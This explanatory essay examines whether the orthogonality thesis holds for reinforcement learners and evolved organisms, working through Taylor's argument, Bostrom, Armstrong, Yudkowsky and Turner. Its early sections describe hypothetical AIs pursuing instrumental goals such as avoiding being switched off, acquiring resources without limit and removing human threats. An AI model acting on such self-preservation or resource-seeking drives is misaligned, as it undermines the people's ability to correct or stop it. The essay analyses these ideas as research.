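# Does the orthogonality thesis hold for realistic agents? Reinforcement learning and evolution as test cases

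## The orthogonality thesis and the argument against it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent of each other. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured the two as perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point is a possible agent. He claimed that an agent of almost any intelligence "could in principle" have almost any final goal. He reasoned that searching for good plans is a separate task from choosing what the plans are for, so a powerful search can serve any goal.

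Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which leaves out good judgement about which ends deserve pursuit. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at getting what he cares about, and that is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The thesis also does not require morality to be subjective, because an agent might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

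Bostrom adds the caveats that a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, so engineers who knew how to build a superintelligent system might still find it hard to give it the goal they intended.

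The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, such an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and still keep that goal. This matters to arguments about AI risk because it means we can't assume a machine will be benevolent just because it is superintelligent. Bostrom also argues that a machine with a goal that looks as harmless as calculating the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire resources without limit and remove threats to itself, and that humans could be both a resource and a threat.

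### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because reaching it helps with something else. The paperclip maximizer's only final goal is to make paperclips. Its many instrumental goals include getting steel, getting the energy it needs to obtain steel, and avoiding being switched off.

Most of that list would be the same for an agent that cared about something other than paperclips. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a paperclip maximizer with a staple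 maximizer in *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* (2025). Both would learn to harness the energy of stars, and they would behave in much the same way for most of their history, until one began making paperclips and the other staples. Taylor proposes to measure an agent's intelligence by how far it tends to attain such means, a quantity referred to here as instrumental achievement.

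Bostrom makes two qualifications that bear on the argument against the thesis. The first is that an agent can pursue a means without having a drive to pursue it. Most people have good reason to file their tax returns, since trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to fill in tax forms. The second is that a means useful to most agents may not be worthwhile for a particular one. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now has little use for.

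### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a machine learns what to do from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a chess position, and takes an action, such as a move. The environment then changes to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A rule called the reward function determines the reward, and in the simplest case a human designer writes it.

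A training method of this kind favours behaviour with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy is a rule that gives an action (or the probabilities of various actions) for each state. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state onwards if it follows a given policy.

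Taylor explains value functions with a small environment that, with some invented numbers, can also illustrate the rest of the argument. It has three states: start, left and right. From start, action L leads to left and action R leads to right. An agent that reaches left or right stays there forever. Suppose start gives no reward, left gives 1 at every step, right gives 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of left is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and the value of right is 20. The best policy from start is to take R, which gives start a value of 0.9 × 20 = 18.

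The start state has no reward, and its value of 18 comes entirely from the rewards that follow it. In discussing her own version of a value function, which has no rewards or discounting, Taylor makes the general point that a value function covers the worth of means as well as ends. A reward function need not, because the designer can reward the end alone and let the agent learn which states are worth passing through.

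The agent has to learn these numbers during training by trying different actions, which researchers call exploration. An agent that happens to go left on its first attempt, and then always repeats what worked, will never learn that going right gives twice the reward. Designers therefore make agents depart from their current best guess some of the time. This takes very little time when there are only two actions, but in a large environment an agent may try a great many things before it receives any reward.

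Agents can turn experience into behaviour in two broad ways. A model-free learner adjusts its policy or value estimates directly, without modelling how the environment works. A planner learns or starts with a model of where each action leads, then uses it to calculate which course of action would bring the highest return. If the designer swaps the rewards so that left gives 2 and right gives 1, the model-free agent still goes right, because its stored estimates reflect the old rewards and only new experience can correct them. The planner's model already includes the fact that L leads to left, so once it has the new reward function, it recalculates and goes left immediately.

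*Orthogonality is expensive*, a 2023 essay on machine-learning systems, relates this contrast to the orthogonality thesis. In a full planner, the goal is a separate part that someone can replace without changing the rest. In a model-free learner, the reward function has shaped the machinery that selects actions, so a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another. This point concerns changing an agent's goal after training, whereas Taylor's argument compares the agents that result when the same learning method is trained from scratch on different reward functions.

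### Natural selection

Natural selection also sorts designs by their results. Organisms differ from one another, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Over many generations this can produce the appearance of design. Hannah Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) describes Darwin's insight as the idea that traits exist because they help organisms survive and reproduce. Some organisms, such as the sterile workers of certain insect species, do not reproduce at all. One explanation uses inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, in proportion to relatedness. Fitness corresponds to the designer's objective in reinforcement learning, though only by analogy, since evolution has no designer. The analogy illustrates the premise of Taylor's argument, that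 selection depends on what a motive leads an organism to do and not on what the motive is about. Hunger spreads because it leads animals to eat, whether or not they have any concept of fitness.

### Taylor's five steps

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, had already objected that "could in principle" in Bostrom's formulation is ambiguous. An agent might exist in the mathematical sense for every pairing of intelligence and goal, even if some pairings are much more natural and likely than others. She distinguished a weak form of the thesis, that such agents can exist, from a strong form, that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. She thought human moral reasoning counted against orthogonality, but came to regard it as a conceptually tricky case and looked for clearer ones.

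Taylor described what she found in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and rationality. The comment appears under *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a post in which another writer makes a different argument and concludes that the thesis mostly survives. Taylor wrote the comment after 11 August 2025, since she cites an essay she published that day. It is an informal sketch of a few hundred words. She hedges its most important claims with "probably" and "something like", and reports no experiment of her own.

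The sketch depends on the idea of an architecture, which is a set of possible agents that share a design and a learning method but differ in their settings, including the goal. An architecture is orthogonal if changing an agent's goal, within some stated class of goals, doesn't change its intelligence. In these terms, her argument has five steps.

1. In reinforcement learning, some reward functions produce more instrumental achievement than others, and rewarding an agent for useful means can work better than rewarding it for the end itself.
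2. Evolution shows the same thing, because organisms do not carry inclusive fitness as a motive.
3. So neither reinforcement learning nor the set of nervous systems that evolution had to work with is an orthogonal architecture.
4. The same is true of almost all architectures.
5. So the most defensible version of the thesis, which is that at least one orthogonal architecture exists, says little about the agents that actually exist, even if it is true.

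For the first step, Taylor points to agents that learn to play the video game Minecraft. She writes that rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice, and that an agent is much more likely to win if it also earns reward for exploring and gathering resources, a method engineers call reward shaping. She describes the resulting agent as misaligned because its reward function is not the one its designers really care about, although the agent serves them better.

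Taylor begins with an observation about how often the agent wins, which is the designer's own standard, and draws a conclusion about how much the agent attains of the convergent means, the things that are useful for nearly any goal. These are different measures, though they will tend to rise together in a game that nobody can beat without gathering resources. She also writes "goals (reward functions)", as if the two terms were interchangeable, and so assumes that an agent pursues what its designer rewards.

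Rewarding the means does not always help, either. Marklund and co-authors give a simple example in which an agent does badly by a person's true goals because its reward function very slightly mixes his final goals with his instrumental ones. Taylor needs only the weaker claim that, for some learners, some reward functions of this kind do better than the direct one.

In the second step, Taylor considers an animal whose nervous system directly encodes the goal of spreading its genes. Such an animal would seem likely to have high fitness, so if the same machinery could pursue any goal equally well, one would expect to find animals like it. Taylor observes that humans, at least, are not like this, and concludes that the space of designs in which evolution operates is probably not orthogonal. She suggests that, as in the Minecraft case, this may be because the means are easier to pursue over short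 periods than the distant end is. As a hint of this, she mentions fixed action patterns, which are stereotyped sequences of behaviour such as a goose rolling a stray egg back into the nest. The animal behaves as if carrying out the sequence were a final goal, and the sequences that have lasted happen to promote fitness. On this picture, inclusive fitness is what Taylor calls a "meta-value", a standard for comparing organisms together with their values, which the organisms themselves need not hold.

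Step 3 follows from the first two if one accepts the definition of an orthogonal architecture and treats instrumental achievement as a proxy for intelligence. The result would be uninteresting if the only exceptions were self-defeating goals. An agent that aims to die as fast as possible will not amass much energy or knowledge, and Taylor thinks that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the thesis's two best-known proponents, would readily grant such cases. She is looking instead for goals whose pursuit leads to more instrumental achievement than pursuing most other goals would within the same architecture.

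In the fourth step, Taylor generalises from two cases and offers the result as the form a thesis might take. She writes that, relative to an architecture such as reinforcement learning, there are almost always "especially smart values", and that evolution will tend to arrive at them by trial and error. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, makes a related argument that emphasises competition. It argues that among agents that arise, persist and improve themselves in rich environments, goals whose pursuit naturally involves intelligence and keeping options open have a Darwinian advantage over goals whose pursuit does not. This is a claim about which goals will be common after long competition, whereas Taylor's would apply even to an agent with no rivals, provided that its architecture made some goals easier to pursue well than others.

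In the last step, Taylor concedes that some architecture is orthogonal, and she treats that claim as the steelman, the strongest version of her opponents' position. She disputes its relevance to agents that people have built or that evolution has produced. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized people who argue about AI risk for tending to move from the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely. Taylor objects to a similar inference, that existing designs are orthogonal because some possible program is.

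She applies the point to humans, suggesting that a tendency to engage in moral reasoning might raise fitness even though the reasoning isn't aimed at fitness, perhaps because morality is a convenient proxy for creatures with a limited ability to calculate. Another forum user asked whose fitness she meant, since people consider it a duty to fight for their country, which may be good for the tribe but is very bad for the soldier.

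## What exactly the thesis claims

People use the term "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims. The table lists each one with the kind of discovery that would refute it.

| Claim | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence form | For every goal and every level of intelligence, some possible agent has both | A goal that no possible agent above some level of intelligence could have |
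| Strong form | Such an agent faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve its goal | An achievable goal that every agent with that final goal pursues less well than an agent doing it for pay |
| Steelman | Some single architecture works equally well with every goal | A proof that every possible architecture does worse with some goals than with others |
| Real-world form | The architectures that people build, or that evolution has found, work equally well with every goal | One such architecture in which one goal makes the agent less intelligent than another goal does |

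The existence form and the steelman are easy to confuse, because both combine "every goal" with "some". In logical notation, the existence form begins "∀ goal ∃ agent", which allows a different agent design for each goal, while the steelman begins "∃ architecture ∀ goal", which requires one architecture that works for every goal. The existence form therefore doesn't imply the steelman. There could be a brilliant paperclip maximizer and a brilliant staple maximizer even if no single design could produce both.

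The strong form entails the existence form, because an agent that involves no extra difficulty must at least be possible. The steelman also entails the existence form if the architecture can reach every level of intelligence. Without that condition, the steelman would be trivially true, because a machine that moves at random is equally unintelligent whatever goal its memory contains. Under the same condition, the real-world form entails the steelman, because the steelman requires only one design, and a design that people already use is enough.

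The reverse entailments do not hold. If some architecture treated all goals alike but was extremely wasteful with each, and every efficient design favoured some goals over others, the steelman would be true, but the strong and real-world forms could both be false. So if Taylor is right that reinforcement learning works better with some reward functions than with others, she has refuted the real-world form but not the other three. To refute the steelman, she would have to show that every possible architecture works better with some goals than with others, and she grants that she can't.

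Refuting the real-world form would not make AI safe, either. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests, without necessarily endorsing the view, that pessimists about AI picture an AI that starts with a useful goal, which shifts slightly as the AI becomes more intelligent. On this reading, goals compatible with human life are such a small part of all possible goals that almost any shift would be disastrous, even if the architecture allowed shifts in only a few directions.

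Bostrom's original wording fits several of these claims. His abstract describes intelligence and goals as axes along which minds "can freely vary", which sounds like a stronger claim than that such agents can exist. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Armstrong defends only the claim that they can exist, because free variation would be hard to define. He points out that anyone can make an agent less intelligent, so only the possibility of highly intelligent agents needs an argument.

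Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the existence form must claim that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. A human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to build an agent with goal G would have to fail, as would every pattern of reinforcement learning and every evolutionary pressure. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and Taylor's argument doesn't depend on any of them. In her Minecraft example, one pattern of reward fails and another succeeds. If the successful agent really has the goal of winning the game, the example even supports Armstrong.

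### The Arbital definitions

The names "existence form" and "strong form" correspond to definitions Yudkowsky gives in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page he and others wrote for the website Arbital. He presents the thesis as a statement about computer science, specifically about which agent designs are possible. These include both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and the thesis makes no prediction about which of them anyone will build. Yudkowsky is arguing against the view that some outcome is inevitable, for example that any AI told to make paperclips would reflect on this goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

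His most general argument is that the design space is enormous. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, which gives many chances for at least one to have a given property. He admits that this argument would work for any property. It also supports only the existence form, because we can't infer from the number of possible minds how hard a particular one is to build or how likely it is.

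Yudkowsky also imagines aliens credibly offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield or looking for a plan that yields more. They would also remember to harvest food and eat while they worked. He argues that if people can do this planning for money, there can be an agent that does it because it wants paperclips, which is the existence form of the thesis.

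The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and can be at least as good at making paperclips as someone paid to make them. It would be false if, for example, an agent had to be unable to see how pointless paperclips are in order to keep wanting them, and this inability made it less intelligent than a superintelligence working for the aliens.

Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be true in practice rather than by definition, so the only difficulty he attributes to the goal itself is finding actions that achieve it. If agents with certain goals had special trouble staying committed to them, or designing successors that shared them, he would count that as evidence against the thesis.

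In the Minecraft example, the agent rewarded only for winning fails, but another agent with the same learning method learns to win once it is also rewarded for gathering resources. A defender could attribute the failure to the difficulty of working out how to win, but if we treat the reward function as the goal, the added difficulty comes from pairing this goal with this learning method. The strong form still survives, because it allows a free choice of design and an agent that planned ahead might not need the extra rewards. Yudkowsky makes a similar reply about curiosity, but limits it to "at least some agent architectures".

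Taylor proposes a more exact reading of the strong form, in terms of the length of computer code. For an agent with a given level of intelligence and a given goal,

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + constant

where each length is that of the shortest program that does the job. If the intelligence takes a million bits and the goal a thousand, the whole agent should take about 1,001,000 bits, plus a fixed amount for connecting the two. The strong form fails on this reading if some goal requires a much longer program than the sum.

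Taylor thinks that the thesis also fails if some goal allows a much shorter program. A goal can reuse concepts that the agent already needs for thinking, which makes the combined program shorter than the two parts written separately. Under a standard assumption that shorter programs are more probable, minds with such goals would also be more likely to arise. But Yudkowsky wrote only that there is no *extra* difficulty, which is compatible with some goals being less difficult. That difference would still matter a great deal for predicting which goals intelligent agents will have.

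### Goals that an architecture cannot hold

Yudkowsky does not defend the real-world form as a general rule, writing that the thesis isn't meant to be true of "every particular agent architecture and every way of constructing agents". He gives AIXI-tl as an exception. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computable environment that could be producing its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. AIXI-tl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, which makes it computable, but it still requires an enormous amount of computation.

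The reward reaches AIXI-tl as part of its sensory data, so the agent can only care about functions of that data. Yudkowsky's example of a goal it can't easily have is creating massive diamonds in the outside world. A designer could reward it for camera images of diamonds, but a convincing fake would satisfy that goal equally well.

Armstrong added the same restriction while revising his paper. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that variants of AIXI work for any utility function plugged into them. In the published version, he wrote that they work for any reward signal, and he claims only that any *measurable* goal can have a matching signal. So his theoretical example of an orthogonal agent covers fewer goals than it did in the draft.

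There may be a similar limit on agents that could really exist. Yudkowsky reports, warning that he may be misquoting, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that powerful agents with limited computation can keep only some goals stable as they change themselves. This might be because a system that retrains its own parts can properly check only goals about sense data. Human-friendly goals could be among those it loses. Christiano did not think this was the most likely outcome, but if it were true, it would count against the strong form of the thesis, because the difficulty would be in keeping the goal rather than achieving it.

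Most work in reinforcement learning uses Markov reward functions, which cannot express every goal. A reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the present step (the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows) and not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, it proves that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works.

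One of the paper's examples is an agent on a grid whose state is its position. Its task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The problem with such tasks is easier to see in a smaller example with two states and two actions, where the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable. If a Markov reward makes both of them optimal, then in each state the two actions must be equally good, so the unacceptable policies, which use the same action in both states, are optimal too.

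These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function. The share of sets with a matching reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the researchers warn that this trend may depend on the environments they chose. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) followed Abel and colleagues' counterexamples with exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve an attitude to risk, and those that depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did.

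A designer can often avoid the problem by adding information to the state. If the state on the grid includes the direction of the last move, the designer can penalize every turn. The agent then has more to keep track of. In the extreme case, rewards depend on the agent's whole history, and learning becomes very hard because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

So an architecture can exclude some goals outright, which is a different problem from the one Taylor describes. Abel and colleagues ignore how rewards affect learning, and their limits would apply even to a perfect learner. In Taylor's example, the designer can easily write a reward for winning Minecraft, but the agent learns badly from it. A defender of the thesis could answer Abel and colleagues' 2021 result by claiming orthogonality only for goals that a Markov reward can express. That wouldn't answer Taylor, because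 rewards for winning and rewards for gathering resources can both be Markov.

### Which goals the thesis leaves out

Even the existence form has exceptions. Armstrong writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and excludes two groups of goals from his version.

One group consists of goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent might want to be much less efficient, like Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, or want to impress people who would prefer it to be much less efficient. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent would have become intelligent. Another agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is a true statement that a given consistent system of reasoning cannot prove, so the agent could no longer succeed if it became that being.

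This exclusion is reasonable, because anyone who claims that two things vary independently has to set aside cases where one is defined in terms of the other. The case for excluding goals that refer to intelligence only indirectly is less clear, because many goals could discourage intelligence in some circumstances. For example, an agent that wants to use as little energy as possible has a reason to stop thinking, though its goal doesn't mention intelligence. If a defender excluded every goal that turned out to make agents less intelligent, the thesis would be true by definition. A fair rule would depend only on a goal's content, not on how agents with that goal turn out to perform. Such a rule would not exclude "win the game" or "spread your genes", so Taylor's two cases remain relevant.

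The other goals Armstrong excludes are those too complicated for the agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. This exclusion is reasonable as engineering, but there is no sharp line between a usable goal and a crippling one, and the line moves as agents get larger. The exclusion therefore implies a small connection between intelligence and goals. Taylor's formula does not need it because the formula already counts the goal's length separately, though it does not count the time needed to check the goal.

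Yudkowsky excludes a different set of goals: those that nobody could work out how to achieve, and those that are contradictory. An example of the first is making a hash (a scrambled code) of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. An example of the second is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. These exclusions follow from the strong form, which compares an agent that wants something with an agent that does it for pay. If neither can succeed, wanting it as a final goal adds no difficulty.

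Armstrong sees no need to exclude contradictory goals. He says an intelligent agent could try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic, and would soon realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. The disagreement comes from how one judges intelligence. An agent with an impossible goal always scores zero if intelligence means success at its own goal, but it could score highly if intelligence means instrumental achievement, because it might collect a lot of energy, knowledge and computing power while trying.

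Yudkowsky also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. This exclusion also seems fair, because the thesis is about outcomes an agent might want. None of the exclusions seems designed to avoid a particular counterexample, but together they make the thesis narrower than "any kind of goal" suggests.

### Diagonality and obliqueness

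Taylor calls the opposite of orthogonality the diagonality thesis, the view that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She takes the diagonal image from the philosopher Nick Land, though she could not find an exact statement of the thesis in his work.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends Land's view. It grants that a genius paperclip maximizer is logically possible, but predicts that capable agents in the real world will increasingly value intelligence itself. It also lists findings that would count against this prediction, such as models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents seeking more intelligence. One reader replied that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings well, and that huge numbers of simple agents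 that copy themselves quickly might beat a few very clever ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

Armstrong argues against convergence on the grounds that designers with almost any goal would want their superintelligence to share it, and would take precautions if they expected its goals to drift. For convergence to be true, these precautions would have to fail for the vast majority of goals. He admits that his argument is weaker against what he calls incompleteness, the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute orthogonality for human-designed superintelligences.

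Taylor also rejects diagonality. The usual theories of ideal rationality allow an agent to have any utility function, and to start with any opinion about matters that no evidence could settle. In 2024 she proposed the obliqueness thesis, that diagonality and the strong form are both false. On this view, some parts of an agent behave neither like beliefs that converge as it gets smarter nor like values that stay fixed. More intelligence tends to change agents' values without leading all agents to the same ones. She guessed that the relation between intelligence and values was about three degrees from diagonal, but admitted she wasn't sure what question she was answering.

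#### The argument from bounded rationality

In one of her arguments, she compares real agents with two ideals. An ideal Bayesian assigns a probability to every possibility and revises it correctly as evidence comes in. An agent with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences ranks its options so consistently that it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function.

She starts from the premise that meeting these ideals in a complex environment takes far too much computation. Less intelligent agents therefore rely on shortcuts, and their beliefs and values tend to be far from the ideals. A defender of the thesis can accept this and still deny that a simple agent must have a different goal from a clever one. A chess program that looks two moves ahead and one that looks twenty moves ahead can both aim at checkmate, defined by the same line of code. But chess is an easy case because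 its rules already define winning, and a simple agent in the open world may have no comparable definition.

She then adds that very intelligent agents will tend towards the ideals, since others can exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could charge them a penny for each swap until they had their original drink again, then repeat the cycle. An intelligent agent would presumably notice this and change its preferences. The best reply is that this pressure affects the form of preferences but not their content. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer can both be perfectly consistent, so this pressure gives neither a reason to become more like the other.

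Taylor concludes that the strong form is false, because some kinds of preference are hard to combine with some levels of intelligence. She also doubts the existence form, because badly inconsistent values would limit how intelligent an agent could be. A defender can reply that a circular ranking of drinks isn't a goal, so the thesis never covered it. That is a fair reply, but it adds another exclusion to the thesis, and this exclusion matters because real people and animals often have inconsistent preferences.

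Taylor uses logical induction as a model of how an agent with limited computation might think. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Their probabilities shift as the algorithm finds connections with other statements, and they can settle at different values in different versions of the algorithm. If an agent represented its values like this, more thinking would change them without making all agents agree. A designer could try to prevent this by storing the utility function separately and never revising it. Taylor doubts that such a clean separation is realistic, partly because researchers have tried and failed to reproduce the properties of logical induction in an ordinary Bayesian system.

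#### The argument from changes of ontology

An agent's ontology is its theory of what exists. Taylor's other main argument begins with the premise that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, as humans did when they learned physics. There is little reason to dispute this.

Her next premise is that a utility function is most naturally stated in terms of some ontology. A goal about paperclips, for example, requires an ontology that includes paperclips, and she suggests that this concept is most natural around the human level of intelligence. To a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics, "paperclip" might be an awkward and arbitrary category. Probably the best reply comes from a commenter on *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, who argues that a smarter agent can have a more complex conception of its goal without having a different goal. A thirsty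 child and a thirsty chemist both want water, although only the chemist knows about hydrogen and oxygen.

The argument therefore depends on Taylor's remaining premise, that nobody knows a satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new ontology. Water is an easy case because chemistry found a single substance where people already thought there was one. A goal that depends on free will or personal identity is harder to translate if physics leaves no obvious place for them. A defender can reply that the lack of a general method doesn't show that translation is impossible, and that a paperclip maximizer needs only one workable translation for one concept. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats the work of translation as a permanent handicap against rivals, though it concedes that the handicap is negligible at the human scale and gives no estimate for larger scales.

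Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips suggests another answer. People paid to make paperclips would also have to decide which odd-looking objects counted, so the need for translation seems to come from the task rather than from wanting paperclips. But the paid workers are trying to predict what the aliens will pay for, which is a fact outside their own minds. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has only its old concept to consult, and if that doesn't settle which objects count, the agent will have to choose. Whether the choice gives it a new goal or only clarifies the old one depends on what it means for an agent to have a goal.

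## What counts as an agent's goal

The goal of a trained agent can mean three things. For example, a program might learn to play a game by trial and error. Its designers judge it by how often it wins, so winning is the designers' objective. Because it almost never wins early in training, they give it a point whenever it picks up a tool, and this rule is its reward function. After training, the program keeps picking up tools even when it has more than it can use and the exit is open, so seeking tools is its learned goal.

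The learned goal matches the reward function here, but it didn't have to. The designers wrote the reward function, but they can only discover the learned goal by studying the finished program. During training, tools earned points and helped with winning, so a program whose goal was to get tools, points or wins might have acted the same way. To find out which goal it learned, the designers could put the program in a room with a pile of tools that earn no points, a switch that gives points without any tools, and an exit that wins the game. A program seeking tools would go to the pile, one seeking points would press the switch, and one seeking wins would leave.

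Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "X-seeker" for a pattern in an AI that favours actions the AI believes will lead to X. X can be as trivial as a closing bracket after an opening bracket in computer code. Calling an AI an X-seeker helps predict what it will do, but doesn't imply that it has a coherent long-term goal or a separate part that stores its motives. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes target states from success metrics. For a program that plays a game, for example, having tools can be the target state and points the success metric. If training stops when the designers release the program, it still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback, whereas people do both at once.

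### Turner's objection

Taylor's Minecraft example compares reward functions, but the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and a trained agent's final goals are the ones it has learned. Suppose one player gets points for tools, another gets points only for winning, and both end up wanting to win. They have the same goal and differ only in skill, so the comparison shows that one training scheme produces a more skilled player than the other.

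Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* for distinguishing reward functions from learned goals. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press the button, since training has reinforced its thoughts about rubbish, not thoughts about reward. A clever robot might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to care about buttons and it would then put away less rubbish.

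He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this, because it isn't true in general of policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to make rewarded actions more likely. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. His conclusion depends only on this weaker claim.

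Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in its world, then training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for getting reward. He adds that natural selection favoured inclusive fitness without producing organisms that aim at it, a claim that is also the second step of Taylor's argument.

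Some theorems guarantee that certain learners will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks they don't apply to realistic agents, because they require the learner to explore far more thoroughly than any real agent could. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If such a theorem applied to a person, and a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, that person would eventually learn to travel there and take it.

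Turner calls reward shaping, the practice behind Taylor's example, "the most prominent counterexample" to the view that rewards represent final preferences. Taylor sees points for tools as a misaligned goal that happens to serve the designers well, while Turner sees them as part of a teaching schedule rather than a goal.

### Replies to Turner

Turner's argument works best for model-free learners, and he added a note in 2023 to clarify that the essay is about the model-free policy-gradient setting. A planner that uses the reward function to compare possible futures does pursue what that function specifies. Turner accepts this for the idealized agent AIXI, but he doubts that real trained systems come to resemble it. So Taylor can reasonably treat the reward function as such a planner's goal.

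Another reply is that reward rarely coincides perfectly with anything else. Suppose a bug in the game gives points for some junk and none for certain tools. A player that tracks points will score slightly higher than one that tracks tools, so further training should push a tool-tracking player towards tracking points. This works well against the example of the red object, which assumes a perfect match. But a small advantage may have no effect if the player never tries the better behaviour, or if its existing habits already earn nearly all the available points. The outcome depends on the algorithm and on what the player tries, so the defensible claim is that an agent need not come to want reward. Turner himself expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, and says he can't rule out strong reward-seeking, since some people seem to be motivated that way.

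Language models pose a harder problem for Turner's argument. The robot in his example learned to deal with rubbish before it had any concept of reward, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

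Even if Turner's critics are right, that doesn't justify treating reward functions as goals. If every trained agent came to want reward for its own sake, the player rewarded for tools and the player rewarded for winning would have the same final goal. Comparing them would again show nothing about how different goals affect intelligence. Taylor's argument requires agents to want the things their reward functions count, such as tools or wins.

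### Two versions of Taylor's first step

The first step of her argument therefore splits into two claims:

- **Reward-function version:** under the same learning method, some reward functions produce agents with more instrumental achievement than others.
- **Learned-goal version:** within one architecture, agents with some learned goals have more instrumental achievement than agents with others, and the goals cause the difference.

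The reward-function version is easier to test because researchers can change the reward function and keep everything else the same. It is enough for Taylor's third step if "goal" in the definition of an orthogonal architecture means the goal function, the setting that specifies what the architecture should pursue. It also matters to engineers, who control the reward function directly. But the learned-goal version is closer to what Bostrom meant, and it needs more evidence.

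| Evidence | Reward-function version | Learned-goal version |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that differ only in the reward function, with a measure of what each agent attains | Can support it directly | Cannot support it without tests of what the agents pursue |
| Tests of what agents choose in unfamiliar situations | Cannot support it | Can identify learned goals, but not their effect on intelligence |
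| Both together | Can support it | Can support it if the agents had equal opportunities to learn |
| A planner that receives different reward functions | Can support it | Can support it, because the planner pursues what its reward function specifies |

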